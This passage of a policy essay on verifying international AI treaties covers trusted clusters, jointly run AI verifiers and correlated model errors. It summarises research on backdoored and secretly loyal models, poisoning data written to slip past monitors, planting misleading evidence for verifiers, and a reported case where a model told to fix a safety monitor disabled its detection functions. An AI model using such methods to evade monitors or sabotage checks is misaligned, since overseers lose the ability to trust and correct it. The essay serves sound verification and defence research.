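The monitored state's best protection is a limit on the total information the cluster releases, whatever inspectors ask. Suppose the parties allow 1,000 bits a year, or about 125 characters of text. Reporting whether each of 300 checks passed would use 300 bits. Reporting only how many failed would use nine, and reporting only whether all of them passed would use one, but inspectors would learn less about where to look next. Allies can pool their answers, so the limit has to cover the answers given to all the states combined.

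The limit also has to cover delays and breakdowns, because a program could send a signal by answering late or crashing at a chosen moment. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 200,000-chip data centre could send about 1,000 bits a day by choosing when replies break off, while keeping to the normal number of hardware failures. Their estimate is for an operator secretly sending information out of its own facility, but an inspector's program could use the same method. A trusted cluster could prevent this by releasing its answers at fixed times.

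The monitored state's guards can also compare the answers with what they expect. An honest developer knows that every segment should match, so an answer of "match" reveals only compliance. Several unexpected failures might mean that a program is leaking information. But the guards must not be able to suppress an unwelcome answer, so the parties could count a missing answer as a failed check. They could also set aside part of the limit for investigating disputes.

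### What exists and what is still a design

| Component | Position in 2026 | Estimated time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | Mostly careful record-keeping | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Confidential Computing in AI services | The hardware exists, but the main services do not offer it | 2–3 years (*Beyond Training*) |
| Partial re-execution | A working prototype for cloud customers | 1–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
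| Security processors in sealed cases | Design | 2–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Cluster that rivals secure jointly | Design | Possibly years of joint work (Scher and Thiergart) |

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, rates confidential inference as close to ready because several cloud companies already have the equipment, but it found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service for customers. Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024, so their range for partial re-execution runs from late 2025 to late 2029. They rate its feasibility as medium and assume strong political support, which has not yet appeared.

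The jointly secured cluster will probably take the longest. Engineers can improve repeatable software or build a prototype without asking a rival government, but they can't test whether Chinese and American security officials would both accept a building until both have tried to find its weaknesses. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then inviting the best available attackers, including intelligence agencies, before anyone mass-produces the equipment. They expect that states will be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

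Funding has been small for a task of this size. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for security processors in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. At $30,000 per H100, the chips alone for a trusted cluster of 1,000 would cost $30 million.

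## One AI verifier operated jointly by rival states

A trusted cluster can repeat a developer's calculations in secret, but checking compliance with some rules also requires reading the developer's files and judging what they mean. A joint AI verifier would read them inside the sealed building and report its finding to every government at once. Governments would then have to decide whether to trust that finding, as they did with the green light on a warhead device, but nobody can take a large AI model apart and check what each piece does.

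### What a sealed AI inspector could do

A power meter can't detect whether a developer has broken a rule against training models to hide their abilities in tests. An inspector would have to read the training code and data, notice an odd experiment and work out what it was for. A developer would be unlikely to let a rival's engineer do this, because the engineer would leave knowing the developer's best methods. An AI verifier would retain nothing it read once its operators had erased its working memory and notes, because a model's weights don't change as it reads.

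An AI verifier would also work fast. Scher and Thiergart cite figures for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which processed about 5,000 input tokens a second on 16 chips. That comes to 432 million tokens a day, about as much as 2,700 people could read in eight hours at 250 words a minute. Human inspectors might take months to read a large project's code, and by then the developer would have replaced much of it.

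A verifier could also run experiments. Scher and Thiergart point out that testing a model properly may require repeated experiments, extra training and direct access to the weights, and that a state would be reluctant to give this much access to people working for a foreign government. They suggest that rivals could jointly build an "evaluations bot" to do this work. Trusted models could also search surveillance video from data centres for signs of a violation.

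Governments without AI experts would gain the most, as governments without nuclear laboratories do from the IAEA's findings.

### Who has proposed it

Scher and Thiergart rate this kind of secret analysis as moderately feasible and estimated in November 2024 that it would take one to four years to develop. They warn that a model capable enough for the work may not be trustworthy. It would also have to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its rules.

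Shumailov and colleagues propose a more general version in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025). They argue that a capable model could sometimes act as a trusted third party for people who don't want to show each other their data. The model would keep no memory between uses, and the parties would restrict what it could output. If two people wanted to compare private information, for example, they might allow it to answer only "first" or "second".

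*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working prototype. In one example, two parties each have a secret list of suspicious bank accounts and want to know which kinds of illegal activity appear on both. A language model reads the lists inside protected hardware. A second program checks the model's answer for secrets and rewords the answer if it finds any. The prototype includes this step because protected hardware doesn't stop a model from revealing private data in its answers. In a treaty, rewording could change the meaning of a finding, so the states would need to keep the original sealed and check the reworded version against it.

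Other proposals keep the analysis separate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint development would give a rival a chance to insert "verification backdoors" and then pretend to comply.

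### Hidden loyalties

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A verifier with a backdoor might judge thousands of projects correctly but approve any project whose code contained a certain variable name.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favour one politician under narrow conditions and to behave normally otherwise. The favouritism appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger it. They then tried five ways of getting each model to reveal it, with 30 attempts for each. None succeeded when the prompts didn't use knowledge of whom the model favoured. With that knowledge, direct questioning worked in 7 to 17 per cent of attempts.

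Two rival states would at least know which loyalty to look for in the verifier. If each attempt to detect it has a 10 per cent chance of success, 30 independent attempts have a 96 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. But when harmful examples made up an eighth or less of the training data, direct questioning revealed the models' harmful habit at most 3 per cent of the time, even though they still had it.

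Reading the training data worked better. An AI monitor picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, although more of the examples it flagged were harmless. If both states could read everything used to train the verifier, they would have a fair chance of catching a crude attempt to corrupt it.

A more careful attacker could get past such a monitor. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave without triggering a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and Anthropic has other defences besides this monitor. But a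 state that helped build a joint verifier would have much the same advantage, because it would insist on seeing the screening program before trusting it.

Even data that has almost no effect when tested alone can be dangerous. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

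Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple statistical model. The name and the task of writing numbers always appear together in the first 5,000 lists, so training can link German with the task, and the habit then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The added lists involve the same task without any link to German, so only the name sets the first lists apart.

Two states building a verifier together might each contribute half the training data and test the other's half by training a trial model on it. Both trial models could behave perfectly even if the model trained on the combined data had a backdoor. The states would therefore have to test the combined data, and they would need to find the backdoor's trigger. They could try every common first name, but if the trigger could be any two words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion possibilities.

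The language experiments used models with about four and eight billion parameters, far smaller than a capable verifier would be. The attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples and worked best when the added data closely resembled them. Removing the name from the poisoned lists eliminated the effect, so replacing names and other incidental details before training might help. But the attack doesn't depend on copying habits from another model. Clarke and colleagues got a similar result with old and modern bird names taken directly from a book.

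Governments may not yet be able to settle the question by looking inside the finished model. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult. The team has made more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

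Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic and offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if it is right, an attacker needs only a few obscure connections to hide a backdoor, so understanding most of the model wouldn't rule one out.

### Confirming which model is running

The states also need to know that the operator is running the model they agreed on. They could hash its weights, the program that runs it, its settings and its written instructions. The instructions matter as much as the weights, because one extra sentence telling the verifier to give the developer the benefit of the doubt could change its findings.

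The inspector can then send the protected hardware a new random number, and the hardware signs a statement that lists what it has loaded and includes the number. This prevents the operator from reusing an old statement from when the right program was running.

Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and they leave out attacks that extract secrets from physical signals such as power use. Both assumptions are reasonable for two banks but not for the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart write that Nvidia didn't design its version to resist advanced physical attacks.

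### Evidence written to mislead the verifier

The monitored state produces most of the files that the verifier reads, so it can write some of them to deceive it. A programmer could write in a code comment that inspectors had already approved a forbidden experiment, or hide a jailbreak in a log. Human inspectors can be fooled too, but a state could try thousands of lies on an AI verifier and erase its memory after each one, which it can't do with a person.

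The monitored state will want a copy of the verifier, since it has little reason to accept an accusation based on a model it hasn't examined. With a copy, however, it could try different texts until it found one that misleads the model. If one attempt in a thousand works, 5,000 independent attempts have more than a 99 per cent chance of finding such a text.

Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler kind of verifier. One state would write a program to look for forbidden requests to another state's AI models, and the other state would have to run it without seeing how it works. The program could report only whether a request was permitted. A multinational committee might then examine the flagged requests on computers with no outside connection.

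They argue that such a program could miss most prohibited requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably involve many of them. If it caught only 1 per cent, it would have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 500. This calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught, but a state that found one reliable way to disguise its requests could use it for all 500.

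Timing is a better defence for training records. If the developer has to hash its files as it creates them, the states can train or choose the verifier afterwards. A developer that hashed its files in March couldn't have tested them against a verifier that didn't exist until June. A trick that worked on older models might still work on the new one, but the developer couldn't check that before hashing the files.

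### How often AI auditors are right

An honest verifier may still not be good enough at the work. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises a test on 11 AI safety research projects whose code had been sabotaged. The best AI auditor scored 0.77, meaning it would rate a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one 77 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. People working with AI help scored slightly lower than the best AI auditor.

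That score would be poor for verification. If the suspicion scores of honest and sabotaged projects follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor that wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest projects would catch only about 27 per cent of the sabotaged ones. Newer models may well do better, because AI has improved quickly since April, but anyone hiding a violation will have newer models too.

Auditors do better when the misconduct is obvious. In a transcript published by Anthropic, a model was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and instead made the monitor's detection functions return empty results. The audit exposed this, but Anthropic described the focus on overt sabotage as the work's main limitation.

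Because violations are rare, even a much better verifier could raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest projects. If it inspects 500 projects and one breaks the rules, it will raise about ten false alarms and probably one true one. Governments would need a way to tell them apart before acting.

### Replaying the verifier's work

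States could depend less on the joint verifier by distributing its inputs and outputs. Each government would keep hashes of the evidence, the model and the full output. Two or more guarded stores would hold sealed copies of the originals. Records that reveal little, such as a whole site's power use, could go directly to each government.

To replay an inspection, a second team would load the sealed copies, run the same model with the same instructions and settings, and compare the result with the recorded output. The team should use machines that the first operator never controlled. If the evidence included secret code or weights, the replay would have to happen inside a trusted cluster.

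The replay must cover everything the verifier wrote while working, as well as its conclusion. A different model could match the conclusion by chance, since two models answering "compliant" or "violation" at random would agree half the time, but it would almost certainly not write the same 10,000 tokens of working. If the verifier ran experiments or used other programs, the record must include every result it received, because a single different number early on could change what it investigates.

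Models often generate text partly at random, so the states also have to fix the random numbers before the inspection. Otherwise an operator could repeat the inspection until it got the answer it wanted. If the verifier misses a particular violation 10 per cent of the time, an operator who can try 22 times has about a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report. The states would prevent this by drawing the random numbers jointly after the developer has handed over the evidence.

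An exact match is realistic for a model that only reads and writes, because inference is easier to repeat exactly than training. A match would show that the operator hadn't swapped the model or edited the report. But if the model had a backdoor that made it approve a forbidden project, every replay would reproduce the false approval.

Each state would have to run a model it chose on the same evidence to find such flaws. If the joint verifier passes a project that a national model flags, experts can look at the files that caused the different results. The two models may still share some errors, particularly if their developers trained them on similar data.

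| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the evidence with its hashes | Files that somebody changed after the developer handed over the hashes | Files that were false from the start |
| Replay the same model | A swapped model, changed instructions or an edited report | A backdoor or mistake in the agreed model |
| Run a different model | A backdoor or mistake that the second model doesn't share | A mistake that both models make |
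| Check the stated reasons against the files | Invented or misread evidence | Evidence that the report left out |

### What the stated reasons are worth

A verifier that had to explain its findings would give national experts more to examine than one that only answered yes or no. But its explanation might not describe how it reached the finding. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, reading their written reasoning may become a less effective way to discover a hidden motive.

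Explanations can still be useful if they refer to evidence. Suppose the verifier reports that lines 200 to 240 of a file train the model to fail a safety test. An expert can open the file and check whether this is true, regardless of why the verifier looked there. If the verifier reports only that the project "appears compliant", the expert has nothing specific to check.

A long explanation can also leak secrets. Under the example limit of 1,000 bits a year for a trusted cluster, a one-page explanation of 3,000 characters would use 24 years' allowance. National experts could instead read the full explanation inside the cluster and send home a short conclusion. That would protect the developer better, but the experts would leave remembering some of what they read, which is the problem the AI verifier was supposed to avoid.

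### Findings that carry their own proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct by multiplying. This check works whether the answer came from a friend, an enemy or a faulty computer.

Mathematical proofs can work the same way. A proof written in the language Lean includes every step in a form that a fairly small program can check. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), an internal Claude model found the results, and Lean has checked the proofs. Someone who distrusts Anthropic and its model can therefore run the checker and rely on the theorems.

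People still had to decide what the theorems meant. One of the papers describes a new attack, and a panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that it didn't break the encryption standards the United States has adopted. Similarly, a proof that a developer's program meets a certain condition would not establish whether the treaty requires that condition.

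Proofs about software are the closest match to what a treaty would need. According to the title of a post listed in Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. An AI model could, for example, write a proof that the program in a monitoring device never releases its signing key. Each state would check the proof on its own computer. The states would still need other evidence that the device runs that program and that its chip has no flaw.

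Other findings can include evidence that is easy to check without being a mathematical proof:

| Question | What the verifier could supply | How another state could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the declared operations exceed the limit? | The sum, with the hashed log entries | Repeat the addition |
| Does the training data include a banned file? | The file's location | Open that file under seal and check its hash |
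| Can the monitoring program release its key? | A machine-checked proof | Run the proof checker |
| Can the model carry out a forbidden task? | A recorded success | Repeat it on the same model |
| Is the model unable to carry out the task? | A record of failed attempts | Try other methods, without ever being certain |
| Was an experiment meant to evade the agreement? | An argument based on the files | Have experts weigh it |
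| Does the state have undeclared chips? | Very little from the declared files | Use satellites, chip records and intelligence |

Some hardware questions might eventually join the first group. According to Baker and colleagues, comparing a scanned chip with its published design is an open research problem. If a verifier found an extra circuit, it could report its position, and engineers from each state could look at that part of the scan.

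In most of these cases, an accusation is easier to check than an all-clear. The verifier can support an accusation by producing one forbidden file, but an all-clear is reliable only if the verifier searched everywhere and interpreted the files correctly. If the question is narrow, such as whether any file's hash is on a published list, a state can repeat the search with a simple program. It can't do that for a question about meaning, such as whether any of ten million documents would train a model to deceive inspectors.

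A corrupt verifier would be most dangerous when it reported nothing wrong. Governments could require every accusation to cite a file and line, and dismiss any that didn't. They could not require similar evidence for an all-clear on an open-ended question, so they would have to trust the model or send in another one to check.

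## What separate national analyses add, and what they cost

Separate national analyses of shared monitoring data help only if experts in one country notice things that experts in another missed. Having ten laboratories study the data is little better than having one if they all make the same mistakes.

### Five analysts and one violation

If a state breaks an agreement and each of five national analysts has an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is about 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵). If all five run the same program on the same data, they will either all notice the violation or all miss it, so the chance stays at 40 per cent.

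Having more analysts also means more false accusations. If each of ten independent analysts wrongly accuses an innocent state 2 per cent of the time, at least one of them will do so in about 18 per cent of cases. In a check of 500 honest AI projects, about 90 would be falsely accused by at least one analyst.

Governments can reduce this number by acting only when several analysts agree, but they will then miss more violations. For five analysts:

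| Analysts who must agree | Chance of catching a violation | Chance of accusing an innocent state |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 92% | 9.6% |
| Any two | 66% | 0.4% |
| A majority (three) | 32% | 0.008% |
| All five | 1% | About 1 in 300 million |
| Five copies of one program, under any rule | 40% | 2% |

A majority vote catches fewer violations than a single analyst would, because each analyst misses most of them. Requiring only two analysts to agree looks like a better compromise here. With ten independent analysts, that rule would catch 95 per cent of violations and accuse 1.6 per cent of innocent states.

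A treaty can also use different rules for different steps, which makes sense because a mistaken question does much less harm than a mistaken penalty. The test ban treaty, for example, sets a much higher bar for an on-site inspection than for a request for an explanation.

### When majorities are reliable

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved the first theorem about the reliability of majority votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to a choice between two answers, such as guilty or innocent, and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. In the simplest version, each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above 50 per cent. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

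If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, those figures fall to 32 and 2 per cent.

An overall accuracy score can hide this problem. Suppose 95 of 100 projects comply with the agreement. Analysts who each clear 98 per cent of compliant projects and catch 40 per cent of violations would judge about 95 per cent of all projects correctly, yet a majority vote among them would still miss most violations. States therefore need to measure false alarms and missed violations separately.

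Independence is hard to justify. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the jury theorem's two conditions are in fundamental tension, and Dietrich (2008) concluded that no single interpretation of probability justifies both.

Seismologists may identify 90 per cent of earthquakes correctly, but most of their errors will concern the same few that look like explosions, so the errors aren't independent. On any one of these misleading earthquakes, the seismologists may err independently, but most of them will be wrong, and a larger group will do worse.

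### Whether AI models make different mistakes

National analysts may increasingly rely on AI models, and different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

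Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved. When the researchers used models to grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A national verifier might therefore be too lenient towards a developer's model if the two have a common origin.

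Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

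effective votes = number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

This makes the nine models worth about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. By the same measure, ten people were worth between four and six votes. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong about 9 per cent of those.

Ambiguity in some of the sentence pairs may have made the models' errors look more alike than they would on factual questions. But the panel was still equivalent to only two independent votes in another test with clearer correct answers. By Kohli's formula, five AI verifiers would also be equivalent to about two independent ones. As a rough guide, their chance of catching the violation in the first example would fall from 92 to about 64 per cent.

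Even this may be too optimistic about the hardest cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent, so no voting rule could have helped with those problems. A statistical estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted that all the models would fail on 2.3 per cent.

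Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim:

chance that both accept it = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims, the other accepts 5 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, 0.5 per cent of false claims will be accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises to about 2.5 per cent, five times as many.

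Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, partly by reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one such method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly. Using more accurate models made a bigger difference than using more varied ones.

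They also describe a check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Inspectors could ask each verifier separately whether a training run exceeded a limit and whether it stayed within the limit. A verifier that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. The check can't detect verifiers that consistently answer both questions wrongly.

Some pairs of models seem to err independently on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini over 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 within a group of other models. But on the 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In Kohli's panel, those two developers' models were the most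 similar pair. The versions differed between studies, but the results still suggest that states should test verifiers together on the actual work, since independence on one task may not carry over to another.

Separate analyses can be worthwhile even when they aren't fully independent. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson found that programs different people had written to the same specification did not fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if failures were independent. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than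 two-thirds of the possible trios had no failures.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A vague treaty could likewise cause national verifiers to fail together, even if each government wrote its own software.

Most governments couldn't train a capable model from scratch, so they would probably adapt one of a few existing models. If ten governments adapted the same model, their versions would share the gaps in its training data, and probably any backdoor its developer had hidden in it. The governments might also share chips or monitoring software from a single supplier. States could declare what their verifiers are built from, so that others would know how many of the checks were separate. If most states already use similar models, a human expert or a simple conventional program may add more than another AI model.

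### What the shared data leave out

Even perfectly independent analysts are limited by the data they share. Processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. A good program can make a faint signal easier to see, but it can't recover one that the sensor never recorded or that somebody removed before sharing the file.

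Suppose that, in the first example, a violation leaves a trace in the shared data only 60 per cent of the time, and each analyst notices two-thirds of the traces. Each analyst still catches 40 per cent of violations, but five analysts together catch 59.8 per cent instead of 92. Even a thousand analysts could exceed 60 per cent only by guessing. If a better sensor recorded traces of 80 per cent of violations, the same five analysts would catch almost 80 per cent.

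The limit applies only to the shared data, so an analyst with other evidence can do better. A government that ignores evidence from outside its own system can also do worse than the available data allow, as the United States did in 1997.

### The Kara Sea earthquake

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Russia's Arctic nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya. According to press reports, American satellites had also seen what looked like preparations for a test. Four days after the event, the United States formally told Russia that it had probably carried out an underground nuclear explosion.

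The event was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) explains that the first American analysis used only stations in the government's own monitoring system. One of them, in southern Finland, was almost equally far from the earthquake and the test site. The lag between compressional and shear waves was therefore nearly the same as for a Soviet nuclear test in 1990, and analysts concluded that the signal came from the same place.

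A publicly accessible station in northern Finland was better placed to distinguish the two locations. Richards and Kim (1997) found in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* that the lag there was about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 test, so the event couldn't have happened at the test site. The waves also looked like those of an earthquake. The prototype of the test ban's international data centre had located the event automatically about an hour after it happened, and its analysts later placed it under the sea.

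Independent seismologists soon published analyses that contradicted the accusation, but the US government was slow to withdraw it. Richards and Kim report that the Pentagon allowed the director of the data centre to present its results at a September research meeting, then withdrew permission. According to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, a newspaper report from that October, some officials and scientists blamed the delay partly on distrust of Russia and partly on reluctance to admit a mistake.

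On 4 November, eleven weeks after the accusation, the CIA announced that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but it still would not say whether it had been an earthquake or an explosion (Arms Control Association, *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion*, 1997). Open data eventually made the original claim impossible to maintain.

The two sides of the American debate then drew opposite lessons from the event. The CIA's panel of experts said it showed how hard it was to identify very small tests. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* argued that it showed how well the unfinished network already worked, since the earthquake was equivalent to only about 100 tons of TNT, a tenth of the size the network was designed to identify. Russia's foreign ministry suggested that the charges in the American media were connected with the Senate's debate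 on ratifying the treaty, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*.

Scientists also used open data to challenge India's claims about its nuclear tests in May 1998. India said that three explosions on 11 May had a combined yield of about 55 kilotons. Van der Vink and colleagues estimated about 12 kilotons from the seismic waves, possibly anywhere from 5 to 25. Two days later India announced two more explosions, with a combined yield of up to 0.8 kilotons. A public station 750 kilometres away in Pakistan recorded neither, although it should have detected a well-coupled explosion as small as 10 tons.

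In both cases the recordings were clear enough to rule out a government's claim. The evidence on the 2020 event near Lop Nur was much weaker, so governments and experts could reach different conclusions that were all consistent with it. Open data are therefore more useful for showing that a claim conflicts with good measurements than for settling a dispute when the measurements are poor.

### Experts with an employer

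National analysts usually answer to a government that may want a particular result. Research on expert witnesses suggests that working for one side can affect even people who try to be fair. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess the credibility of a witness statement. They told each participant that he or she had been hired by the defence, the prosecution's side or the court. The final credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more than those working for the prosecution's side did.

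Half the participants used a structured method for comparing explanations, designed for intelligence analysts, but it made no significant difference. The experiment used only one case and probably understates the pressure on a government scientist, whose career may depend on the answer. Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier research in which experts' risk scores depended on who they thought had hired them. The effect was stronger with a less standardised test, which is a reason for states to agree on detailed methods before a dispute begins.

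AI analysts are even easier to influence. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses using four models and three datasets. Some instructions described the hypothesis as implausible, while others strongly encouraged the model to find support for it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the encouraging instructions than with the skeptical ones, depending on the dataset. Much of this difference remained among analyses that a separate AI auditor had accepted as valid. A government could therefore run hundreds of defensible analyses and publish only those it liked. States could make this harder by recording their instructions and the number of planned runs in advance, then releasing every result.

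However, disagreement doesn't prove dishonesty. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 73 teams of researchers tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and no two teams obtained the same set of numerical results. The researchers' beliefs and expertise explained little of the variation.

Agreed methods can also preserve an old mistake. Richards and Kim recall that research in the 1970s found different seismic magnitudes for explosions of the same size at Soviet and American test sites. The US government changed how it estimated Soviet yields only after more than ten years of argument. Under the relation between magnitude and yield used earlier for Lop Nur, overstating the magnitude by 0.2 would make a permitted 150-kiloton test look like one of 277 kilotons. States should therefore set a date for reviewing the agreed methods.

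States can also reduce disputes over small breaches of a limit by agreeing to tolerate them. Van der Vink and Paine describe a provision in two American-Soviet treaties that tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year of the 150-kiloton limit, because nobody could predict a weapon's yield exactly. A cap on AI training could include a similar margin.

Political loyalty can reduce the number of independent verdicts as much as shared software can. If ten governments belong to two blocs and always follow their bloc's leader, they supply only two independent verdicts, and a majority vote shows only which bloc is larger. A finding is much more persuasive when it goes against the interests of the government making it, such as when an ally of the accused state confirms the violation.

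### States without enough experts

Many governments could not analyse AI monitoring data themselves, just as many test ban members lack a working national data centre, but they could pool their experts in regional centres. Suppose twenty small states each have a 5 per cent chance of noticing a violation and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent state. If they work independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one notices a violation and a 33 per cent chance that at least one suspects an innocent state. If they instead fund four regional centres, each with a 40 per cent chance of noticing a violation and the same 2 per cent chance of false suspicion, those chances become 87 and 8 per cent.

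The centres would need different software and funding sources to stay independent. If one rich country supplied all four, agreement among them would be much weaker evidence. A government might also doubt a centre whose staff came mainly from a hostile neighbour, so governments should be free to ask another region's centre for a second opinion.

A small state can rely on an ally's analysis, which is cheaper than doing its own and may draw on useful intelligence the ally has. But the ally's conclusion may be biased. The small state could also ask experts from a rival bloc to examine the same data, and compare their reasons with the ally's. If the rivals agree, it can be more confident than if two allies had agreed.

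Public scientific review draws on the widest range of people and evidence. Richards and Kim counted more than 10,000 seismic stations around the world in 1997, far more than were planned for the test ban network. But researchers depend on grants and read one another's work, so they aren't completely independent. Some also face pressure from governments, as the detention of Youlin Chen shows.

Under an AI agreement, outside researchers could see only the less sensitive records, but they could still test the methods that analysts use on secret material. States could publish invented training records, some with hidden violations, and invite anyone to find out which verification programs miss the violations.

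States could also plant invented cases among real ones without telling the analysts, much as the OPCW sends laboratories control samples. This would show how often each country's analysts miss a violation or accuse an innocent developer, and which countries make the same mistakes. To stop analysts from copying one another, each country could submit a hash of its verdict combined with a secret random number before any country reveals its answer. The countries could then compare their reasoning and correct mistakes, while keeping the original verdicts on record.
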